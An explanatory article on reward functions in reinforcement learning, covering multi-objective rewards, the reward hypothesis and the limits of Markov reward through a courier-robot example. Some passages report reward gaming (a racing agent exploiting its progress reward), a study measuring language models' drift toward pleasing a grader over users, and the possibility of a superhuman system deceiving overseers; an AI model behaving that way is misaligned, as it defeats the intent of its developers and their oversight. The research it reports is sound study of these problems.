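# Selecting, switching among and learning reward functions instead of optimising one fixed reward

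## Reward functions, and what it means to have more than one

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions by giving it numerical feedback. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes something about the environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Programs that play Go, agents that race cars in simulators and large language models are all trained partly this way.

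Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town. Its state is everything that affects what happens next: its position, its battery charge, the parcel on board and the traffic around it. Its policy (π in the formulas) is its rule for choosing an action in each state, which may be partly random. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, also partly at random, since a pedestrian may or may not step out. If the robot observes the whole state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, researchers call the setup a Markov decision process, or MDP. Real robots rarely observe the whole state and have to act on their history of observations, but the MDP is still the standard model.

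A reward function R gives a number to each step, and the return is the total that the agent collects. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the return as a sum that multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t and T is the number of steps. The same policy can earn different returns on different days, because chance enters both the environment and the policy. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all the runs that could happen:

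$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy maximises J. The regret of any other policy is how far its expected return falls below that maximum under the same reward.

The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earning rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 after 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. On that reading, γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second gives a horizon of about two seconds, which is too short for a courier robot. Leaving γ at its default is therefore still a choice about how the robot will behave, even if the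 designer has thought hard about R. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explicitly treats the quantity to optimise as the system designer's decision, not an inherent property of the MDP. For a task without an end, the designer could use the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.

### Three things that people call "the reward"

People use the word "reward" for the training signal, the designer's evaluation criterion and the trained agent's goal. These can differ, and people arguing about what reinforcement learning does to a system often go wrong by switching from one to another.

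The training signal is the number that the training program computes and feeds to the learning algorithm. For the Go program AlphaGo, it was 0 at every step until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Mathewson, 2024, *The Reward Problem*).

The evaluation criterion is the standard by which the designer judges the resulting behaviour. In Go it nearly coincides with the training signal, since the designer wants wins and the program rewards wins. In most tasks the two differ more. Mathewson reports that when Sony AI's engineers rewarded an agent in the racing game Gran Turismo only for progress along the track, it learned to sit behind a fast opponent and collect the reward without risking a collision. The engineers wanted it to win races, so they added a reward for passing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general case with two reward functions.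 The designer's preferences between outcomes are a reward function r\*, which is hard to write down exactly, and the agent optimises a proxy r̂ that only approximates it.

A designer may have good reason to train an agent on a reward that differs from the evaluation criterion. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its "fitness", which serves as the evaluation criterion, is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. They trained agents on 3,240 reward functions and scored each by the fitness the agents achieved. The best one gave rewards that depended on whether the agent was thirsty, and it beat every reward function that depended only on hunger. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*,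 make the general claim that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

The gap can also be an accident. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 expert practitioners to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function that would train the best agent for a version of the same hungry-and-thirsty game. In 53% of cases the reward function failed to encode the task, meaning that an agent that optimised it perfectly would have behaved quite differently from what the expert intended. The experts tended to judge each situation on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. For example, if a reward function gives at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, it is optimal to stand at the water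 and drink forever. The sample was small, but the game has only one goal and a handful of actions, and designers of real systems have far more ways to make such mistakes.

The learned goal is whatever the trained agent in fact pursues, so far as it pursues anything. Training does not copy the reward function into the agent. A policy-gradient algorithm, for instance, shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return, and the finished policy can then run without reward. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* emphasises this point, describing reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". It predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) will not come to value the reward signal itself as their primary aim. In slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agency, de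 Font Reaulx describes the same tension, since theorists want reward both to supply update signals and to be what an agent tries to achieve.

Many people, for example, avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. *Reward Function Design*, a collection of notes on the subject, interprets this as a conflict between the brain's built-in reward, which would score the drug highly, and the person's learned values, which score it poorly and override the built-in reward. The notes class this avoidance as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

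A trained model's goal is hard to identify because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A courier robot that wants parcels delivered and one that wants its delivery sensor to fire will act alike for as long as the sensor works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such goals apart in language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to change what the models believed a grader would reward, made those beliefs conflict with what users or developers wanted, and measured how often the models followed each. The tendency to follow the grader trended upward over the course of reinforcement learning. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, the mean shift in the grader's favour was 33% before modification and 86% in a version that the researchers had deliberately trained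 to exploit flaws in its reward. The higher figure mainly confirms that the method detects the tendency when it is present. The upward trend is harder to reconcile with the 2022 prediction but does not refute it, because a model may cater to a grader as a means to something else, or out of habit, without valuing reward for its own sake.

### Five departures from one fixed reward

Having several ingredients is not the same as having several rewards. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 trained on a weighted combination of many signals from the game, and Mathewson notes that the developers changed the signals and weights only a handful of times. The learning algorithm still received one number per step. According to the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines formally, one such number, accumulated and averaged, is enough to express any goal. The arrangements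 that depart from a single fixed reward differ in what someone or something chooses, and in who chooses, when, and by what criterion:

1. Several rewards optimised together: the designer before training, or the user after it, chooses a policy according to how that person trades one reward off against another.
2. One reward selected from a candidate set: the designer, or a search program acting for the designer, picks a reward function before or during training according to how well it leads agents to do on the evaluation criterion.
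3. One reward active at a time, with switching: a user, a schedule or a rule inside the agent picks which reward counts at the moment, while the agent is running, according to the current task or the most pressing need.
4. A belief over rewards: the agent chooses actions as it goes, with no single reward settled, according to how each action would fare under the reward functions that it still considers possible.
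5. A learned reward: a learning algorithm sets the parameters of the reward function, before or alongside the training of the policy, so as to fit human judgements or demonstrations or to raise a score that the designer supplies.

In the first arrangement, the agent receives a reward vector, which is several numbers at each step that stay separate. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) formally defines this as a reward function that maps each state, action and next state to d numbers, with d at least 2. It adds that designers usually convert the problem straight into a single-reward one, for example by taking a weighted sum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends training a single policy if the user's trade-off is fully known beforehand and unlikely to change. If the trade-off is unknown or may shift, it recommends training a set of policies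 so that the user can pick one later.

Designers commonly select a reward function from several candidates, mostly informally. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which meant writing one, training an agent, looking at the result and revising. Singh and colleagues select systematically, by exhaustive search. In both cases the designer considers several reward functions, but the final agent may have trained on only one.

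In switching, a running agent changes from one reward function to another. Murphy describes goal-conditioned problems, in which the reward is 1 if the agent reaches goal g and 0 otherwise, and g can change from one episode to the next. A single policy takes the state and the goal as input. For the courier, g might be the next address on the list. Singh and colleagues mention an older, related idea called drive reduction, in which the agent earns reward by reducing hunger, thirst or some artificial counterpart.

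An agent's uncertainty about reward can take a mild or a strong form. In the mild form, the agent does not know how much each action pays, but it receives the true reward whenever it acts, so it can try actions and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the harder, strong form, in which the reward function the designer wrote is only evidence about what the designer wants. They reason that a designer thinks of particular training situations and checks that the reward works there. If a courier's designer pictured only pavements, the reward is not reliable evidence of what the designer wants on wet grass. Their agent infers which true objectives could have led a designer to write this reward for that training environment, and then plans cautiously where those objectives differ.

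A learned reward is easy to confuse with a belief over rewards because both start from evidence about what people want, but learning usually ends with a single reward function. Mathewson describes the standard procedure for language models. People rank a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from the rankings to score new outputs. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model on those scores. The reward model gives each output one score, which the policy optimises much as it would a hand-written reward. An agent with a belief over rewards keeps the rival interpretations and can act differently when they conflict. A reward can also be learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations.

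In several of these arrangements, one fixed standard still determines how the rewards are chosen or combined. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that yields the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, and the fitness function never changes. A user with a settled trade-off between two rewards also has a single scale in mind, even if nobody writes it down. It is less clear whether an agent that attends to its most urgent need has such a standard, because its switching rule does not necessarily maximise any total.

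### A courier with three routes

Suppose the courier robot can take any of three routes to the same address. The designer has one reward for speed and another for care, which covers such things as giving pedestrians room and not jolting the parcel. Each route earns a fixed return on each reward over the whole trip:

| Route | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

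Route A is the best under the speed reward and the worst under the care reward, and route B is the reverse. An agent trained on either reward alone would have a clear optimal policy, but that policy would rank last under the other reward. When both rewards count, "the best route" is not yet defined. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that policies have no complete ranking when returns are vectors, so researchers usually create one by assuming a utility function, which turns each vector into a single number.

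The same conflict arises in heavier vehicles. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses separate rewards for safety, time efficiency and energy efficiency, and trains a set of driving policies that covers different weightings of them.

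## Whether a single scalar reward can express every goal

One response to the courier's dilemma is that the designer still has to decide how much speed a point of care is worth. Once she does, every route has a single number again, and the best route is the one with the highest number. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general claim in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that all we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward. Murphy points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

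### Goals as preferences between histories

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues give the phrase an exact meaning. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a preference between histories or, since chance plays a part, between lotteries that yield one history or another. They then ask when some Markov reward puts policies in the same order as the goal does. A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step and ignores everything before it. Their answer is that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms, of which the first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

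1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I cannot compare them" is not an option.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however biased the coin.
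4. Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some coin makes the person indifferent between a sure banana and a toss for the other two.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u, a score for each history whose expected value ranks the lotteries. Write t·h for the history h with the step t placed in front. In terms of u, the fifth axiom means that for any two histories h and h′

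$$u(t\cdot h) - u(t\cdot h') = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(h) - u(h')\,]$$

It follows that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) has the same value whatever h is. Call that value r(t), and

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applying this equation repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on one step. The discount can vary from step to step, and sometimes must, because a constant discount cannot represent every preference that seems rational.

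Decades of psychology experiments have found that people's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that what someone wants is separate from how well they pursue it. Anyone who thinks one reward is too few therefore has to reject at least one axiom as it applies to goals, and which one depends on why they want several rewards. A designer who plans to add the rewards together with fixed weights can accept all five axioms. If she puts care strictly first and uses speed only to break ties, she rejects continuity, because no chance of a faster trip makes up for any expected loss of care. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to get utilities with several dimensions.

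A designer who wants a constraint would reject the independence axiom. Suppose she tells the courier to be as fast as possible provided that expected care is at least 3. She prefers route C (speed 3, care 3) to route A (speed 10, care 0) because only C meets the condition. Now suppose she compares two plans that each choose a route by tossing a fair coin. Both take route B (speed 0, care 6) on heads, but on tails one takes C and the other takes A. The plan with C averages 1.5 for speed and 4.5 for care, and the plan with A averages 5 and 3. Both plans meet the condition, so she prefers the one with A because it is faster. Her preference has reversed, although the only change was to mix the same alternative into both options. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case for constrained problems in general, and a second one in which continuity also fails.

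They raise another objection to constraints of this kind. Before the toss, the designer wants the courier to take route A if the coin lands on tails. Once it has landed on tails, A breaks the rule and she wants C. Her view of what to do next therefore depends on a heads that never came up, which is harder to defend than a breach of independence alone. The objection is weaker if the average covers many real deliveries. A firm that limits average jolting across a month's parcels has good reason to let gentle trips offset rough ones, since the gentle trips actually happen.

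### Tasks beyond the reach of a Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks, in some environments, have no Markov reward that expresses them. They prove this for each of three ways to describe the behaviour a designer wants from a learner: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions the learner might go through.

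The courier can illustrate the proof. It passes two junctions, one after the other, and at each it can keep left or right. Alice does not mind which side it chooses so long as it chooses the same side both times, so that pedestrians can predict it. The acceptable policies are left-left (LL) and right-right (RR). Let R₁ and R₂ be the rewards at the two junctions. The return of each policy is the first reward plus the discounted second one, so

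$$J(LL) + J(RR) = R_1(L) + \gamma R_2(L) + R_1(R) + \gamma R_2(R) = J(LR) + J(RL)$$

Suppose that LL and RR are both optimal, with a return of 10 each. Then the returns of the two mixed policies sum to 20, and since neither can exceed 10, both are exactly 10. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well. No reward works even if Alice asks only that LL and RR each beat both mixed policies, because the left side of the equation would then have to be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which Bob must act differently in the two states, and also mention a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

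Some other tasks can be expressed under the lower standard but not the stricter one. If Alice accepts everything except right-right, no reward can give the three acceptable policies equal returns and the fourth a lower one, but a reward of 1 for each left turn gives all three a higher return than the fourth.

These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could be fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or determines that none exists. It can also look for one reward that works in several environments, though a task may have a suitable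 reward in each environment but none that works in all of them.

The junction problem disappears if the state at the second junction records which way the courier turned at the first, because Alice can then give a reward of 1 for a matching turn and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues therefore trace the failure to their fifth axiom. Alice's preference at the second junction depends on the first turn, and a Markov reward on the original states cannot express that. Whether this counts against Sutton's hypothesis depends on who chooses what the state includes. Abel and colleagues hold the state fixed because a reward that may depend on the whole past is much harder to learn from.

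A scalar reward can always express a task that consists of one policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the construction for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy gives a total reward of 0, and any departure from it lowers the total, so the policy is optimal.

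This proof makes the hypothesis true in a nearly useless sense, because the designer must already know the right action in every state, and then she hardly needs reinforcement learning. The reward also deducts the same amount for a departure that delays the courier by a minute as for one that injures a pedestrian. Training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate argue that a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

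By that stricter test, very few ways of combining several rewards reduce to one. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as some rule for combining expected returns does, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that ranking. The result resembles a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Strict priorities, constraints and maximising the lowest return are not equivalent to any weighted sum, except in degenerate cases, so a single Markov reward cannot express them. Intuitively, if an agent is rewarded separately for speed and care and wants to maximise the lower of the two returns, it should favour care when it has so far earned much more for speed, and speed when it has earned much more for care. Its best action therefore depends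 on its past, which a Markov reward ignores.

Using several rewards makes it possible to express goals that a single reward cannot. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that, for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards can characterise it. Two rewards are enough for the courier at its junctions, if we ignore discounting. The first reward is +1 for going right at the first junction and −1 for going right at the second, and the second reward is the negative of the first. LL and RR have a return of zero on both rewards, while each mixed policy has a return of −1 on one of them, so Alice can accept a policy if neither return is negative.

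Some goals cannot be expressed even as preferences between histories. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to where it started. Two agents might go through the same sequence of events when only one of them had a way back, which it never used. Only that agent meets the goal, because the goal depends on what an agent could have done. Markov rewards typically cannot express this goal.

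### Is scalar reward enough for intelligence?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than Sutton's original hypothesis about goals. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do well, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company.

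Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote this example and agree that an agent with one scalar reward could learn to acquire knowledge, imitate others and use some form of language. But they object to the assumption that the reward must be a scalar. Silver and colleagues had defended this assumption by arguing that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward also covers the special cases.

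On the second ground, Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case. A single reward is a vector of length one, so an agent built for vectors can handle it, whereas reducing a vector to one number loses information. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't settle how the agent should act, because the agent still needs a utility function to rank the vectors. Vamplew and colleagues want to allow that function to take any form. They point out that weighted sums miss some of the best available compromises, those in concave stretches of the Pareto front.

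Attitudes to risk challenge Silver and colleagues' claim more than they acknowledged. Someone may reasonably prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards generally cannot express such preferences. Silver and colleagues' claim can still hold if the designer is free to add information to the state, such as how much the agent has earned so far. Bowling and colleagues note that this works in an example where the designer penalises variable returns.

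Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Even the appetite for salt depends on several signals, from taste receptors to detectors that monitor the blood. One region of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, may represent value in something like a common currency, but the value given to meeting each need changes with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence against a reward with fixed weights on food and water, but weaker evidence against scalar reward as such, since a scalar reward can depend on hunger, much as the best reward in Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid world depended on thirst.

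Vamplew and colleagues make practical arguments that do not depend on whether one number could express the goal. If a self-driving car is trained on one blend of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use, and fuel becomes expensive, its engineers must change the blend and train it again. A car that has learned policies for many weightings can switch to another one. Separate rewards also make it easier to explain afterwards which objective was sacrificed for which, and an agent that notices an unfamiliar trade-off could defer to a person. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They also worry that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes everything to make paperclips. They admit that several rewards would not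 remove that danger, because a superhuman system might deceive its overseers whatever its reward.

They also concede that an agent trained on one scalar might develop internal rewards, as animals have under natural selection, and that the convenience of designing several rewards directly doesn't count against a theoretical hypothesis. Most of the remaining disagreement is about engineering, where the case for separate rewards is strong whenever their weights might change.

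### Whether choosing among rewards is maximising one reward after all

Even an agent with several rewards has to act. This gives rise to an argument that several rewards always collapse into one:

1. An agent that chooses among rewards, or weighs them, uses some criterion.
2. The criterion scores the histories that could result.
3. So the agent maximises one fixed reward after all, namely the one that adds up to this score.

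Bowling and colleagues come close to the same conclusion in a footnote: if Sutton's hypothesis is true, a system that could achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". They also supply the step from 2 to 3. If each history h has a score u(h), pay the agent for each new step t the change that the step makes:

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h·t is h followed by t. The rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so maximising their sum is equivalent to maximising the final score. The fifth axiom is unnecessary because this reward may depend on the entire past.

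The argument for a single scalar reward holds for a courier that weighs speed against care at a fixed rate and calculates the sum itself, but any of its premises can fail for other agents.

The first premise holds only if "criterion" covers any rule at all, including rules that never compare outcomes. A courier robot might follow the speed reward on weekdays and the care reward at weekends, choosing between them only by the day. If the state includes the day of the week, this courier still maximises a reward that gives 0 for whatever it does and −1 for everything else. The same construction works for a robot that drives into a canal every morning, so the existence of such a reward is no evidence about what either robot is trying to achieve.

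The second premise, completeness, assumes that the criterion can compare any two histories. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that the field too often takes for granted, and they question completeness in particular. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may share no common scale, such as happiness and justice. In her example, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not simply greater. The economist Robert Aumann criticised the axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences.

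A small improvement to one option can show whether the designer is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. If she were indifferent between routes A and B, she would prefer A once it became slightly faster. If she still cannot choose, her preferences are incomplete, and no assignment of one number to each route can represent them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

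The courier may take route A today and B tomorrow with no change of view, so its choice on one day does not reveal a fixed preference. This counts against defending the collapse argument on the grounds that the courier must take one route or the other and so completes the ranking. Incomplete preferences can still leave the courier worse off. It might swap A for B, which is not worse, and then B for a slower version of A, which is not worse than B but is plainly worse than A. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Its choices then depend on its history, and a history-based reward could describe them, though an observer might be able to write that reward down only after seeing which route the courier took.

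A criterion can rank every policy without giving a score to each history. The rule "as fast as possible with expected care of at least 3" ranks whole policies by their averages, so whether route A is acceptable depends on how often the courier takes it, which can't be determined from a single trip. Because of the reversal with the coin, no score for individual trips can reproduce the rule. The collapse argument was supposed to cover every agent that chooses among rewards, so it should cover an agent that follows this rule, even if breaking independence makes the rule irrational.

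Even when a score for histories exists, the agent may have no access to it. The reward built from changes in score requires a complete memory, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded agent and a bounded observer may both be unable to compute it. The criterion may also belong to someone other than the agent. In Singh, Lewis and Barto's search, fitness was the designer's criterion, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the agents themselves maximised it.

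An agent's goals can also differ from the criterion that shaped it. Natural selection favours reproduction, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal pursues food, water, sex and company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further and deny that evolution itself works towards an objective. In their account, organisms only have to survive to reproductive age, and lineages that keep producing novelty under this minimal criterion end up with flight, vision and hearing that are good enough. They suggest that a similar process of variation and selection could run inside a brain during a single lifetime and might produce its reward functions, though they acknowledge that such mechanisms remain hypothetical.

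Their picture of a pass mark is too simple for real populations, where animals that reach maturity still differ in how many offspring they leave, but it shows one way the third step can fail. A reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death can be defined, and every survivor earns the maximum, but a process that only removes those that fall short puts no pressure on the rest to become safer.

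## Optimising several rewards at the same time

A designer who keeps speed and care apart needs a model of the task that does the same. The standard one is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. As *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* defines it, it differs from an ordinary MDP only in giving a reward vector at each step. The value of a policy is therefore a vector as well:

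$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\right]$$

A courier that always takes route C has the value (3, 3), with speed first and care second.

The designer can rank some vectors without deciding how much speed a point of care is worth. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. For example, route C (3, 3) would dominate a fourth route that scored 2 for speed and 3 for care, so the designer could discard the fourth route. The Pareto front contains the policies that no other policy dominates. Routes A (10, 0), B (0, 6) and C are all on the front because none of them dominates another.

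To choose among them, she needs a utility function u, also called a scalarisation function. Researchers usually assume only that u rises when one reward rises and none falls. A single-policy algorithm is enough if she knows u. Otherwise, a multi-policy algorithm looks for a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every u the user might have. The less the designer knows about u, the larger this set must be. For example, if the rewards are quantities of goods that a firm will sell on an open market, u must be a weighted sum with the prices as weights, so a small set is enough. The *Practical Guide* advises designers to start from whatever they know about the user, because the full Pareto front may be too large to compute or look through.

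### Why no weighting picks route C

The simplest u is a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on care. Route A then scores 10w, route B scores 6(1 − w), and route C scores 3 whatever w is. A beats C whenever w is above 0.3, and B beats C whenever w is below 0.5, so at least one of them always beats C. C comes closest at w = 0.375, where A and B both score 3.75. A designer who tunes the weights by trial and error will therefore never get the courier to take route C.

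C lies in a dent in the Pareto front. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) call weighted sums' inability to find deterministic policies in such concave regions a fundamental disadvantage. Designers use weighted sums anyway because they are easy to implement. The program can weight each step's reward vector and pass the result to any ordinary algorithm, since summing the weighted rewards gives the same answer as weighting the totals.

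Other rules do select C. If the designer requires care of at least 3 and then takes the fastest route that qualifies, A is excluded and C beats B on speed by 3 to 0. If she uses maximin, which selects the route whose lower return is highest, C wins with 3, since A and B both score 0.

### Averages over many trips, and single trips

Maximin selects C only if the courier has to settle on one route. If the courier may choose at random instead, it can take A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. Its average speed is then 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 and its average care is 6 × 5/8 = 3.75, both higher than C's minimum of 3. But the courier still earns nothing on one of the two rewards on every trip.

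Whether the mixture is better than C depends on when the designer applies u. The scalarised expected return (SER) applies it to the averages, and the expected scalarised return (ESR) applies it to each trip and then averages the results:

$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Here **G** is the vector of returns from one run. When u is maximin, the mixture scores 3.75 on SER and 0 on ESR, while route C scores 3 on both. When u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same score.

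The right criterion depends on the application. In an example from the *Practical Guide*, a commuter with a flexible employer can plan by averages, because an early day makes up for a late one. A commuter who is fined for each late arrival cannot, and neither can a patient who will have only one course of treatment. SER suits the courier firm's monthly limit on average jolting, but a customer who receives a badly jolted parcel doesn't care how gently the others travelled.

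If random mixtures are acceptable, a multi-policy algorithm needs to find only the policies that are best under some weighting of the rewards, because mixing them can match or beat every other point on the front. For the courier, A and B are enough, and C is redundant. But a dam operator can hardly accept a policy with a small chance of opening the gates and flooding the town, however good its average, and patients would object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random. In such cases, the designer also has to search for policies in the dents of the front.

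A firm that cares about averages also does not need the coin. David Blackwell showed how a player can steer a running average of vector payoffs towards a target set. The player finds the point in the set nearest to the average so far and acts to move the average towards it. The courier would take B whenever average care fell behind, and A whenever average speed fell behind. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates this method to max-min training of language models, but points out that Blackwell's guarantee needs a convex target set and exact best responses, which developers do not have when they train a neural network with a learned estimate of value.

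### What a non-linear rule does to learning

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of what follows. This lets the agent ignore the rewards it has already earned, but only if u is a weighted sum. Suppose a courier maximising the lower of its two returns has earned (3, 0) so far, and can finish with a leg worth (2, 2) or one worth (0, 3). The first leg is better on its own, with a minimum of 2 against 0. But the courier's total would be (5, 2) with the first leg and (3, 3) with the second, so the second is better.

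The usual fix is to add a summary of past rewards to the state, but this gives the agent more states to learn about and may still not be enough. Under the ESR criterion, expected value vectors lack the necessary information, so Hayes, Roijers and colleagues (2022) replace them with distributions over returns. Under SER, the agent's best action may depend on what happens in other runs.

Ding and colleagues show this with Space Traders, a task in which a ship flies to another planet and back. On each leg it can fly slowly with no risk, fly directly with a 90% chance of success, or teleport instantly with an 85% chance. The user wants the shortest time that keeps the overall success rate at 88% or higher. The best plan is to fly directly on the way out and slowly on the way back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. A standard multi-objective algorithm settled on this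 plan in only one of 20 training runs. In 13 runs it chose to fly slowly out and directly back, which is equally safe but takes 19.9 units, and in two it chose a plan that missed the required success rate. When the learning rate was gradually reduced to steady the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the slower order.

The agent goes wrong at the far planet, where it compares only the flights home. Direct flight alone meets the 88% requirement there, because the agent takes no account of ships lost on the way out, since those runs never reach this point. It therefore always flies home directly, which means only a slow outward flight can keep the total above 88%. Subtracting a point whenever a ship was lost, and adjusting the threshold to match, produced the best plan in 20 out of 20 runs. When one stop was added between the choice of outward flight and the possible loss, the same repair produced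 the best plan in none of 20. An alternative algorithm that conditions on the whole journey usually succeeds, but its table of values can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Thresholds also magnify small errors. Under a weighted sum, if an error of size ε in the final score makes the agent prefer the wrong action, the user loses at most ε. Under a threshold, a slight overestimate can make an unacceptable action look acceptable. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an error of 0.5 in one estimate leads the agent to choose an action with a utility of −94 over one with a utility of 5.

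### Rules other than the weighted sum

The Chebyshev rule compares each policy with an ideal point, made up of the best available value of each reward, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The courier's ideal point is (10, 6). If the designer divides each shortfall by the ideal value for that reward, the largest shortfall is 1 for routes A and B and 0.7 for C, so C wins. With suitable weights, the rule can reach the dents that a weighted sum misses. However, the designer has to know the ideal point and choose the scales. If she leaves the shortfalls in raw points, the largest are 6 for A, 10 for B and 7 for C, so the courier takes A, the route with no care at all. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) credits Chebyshev scalarisation in one language-model method with keeping safety above a mandatory threshold, but the rule by itself does not guarantee this.

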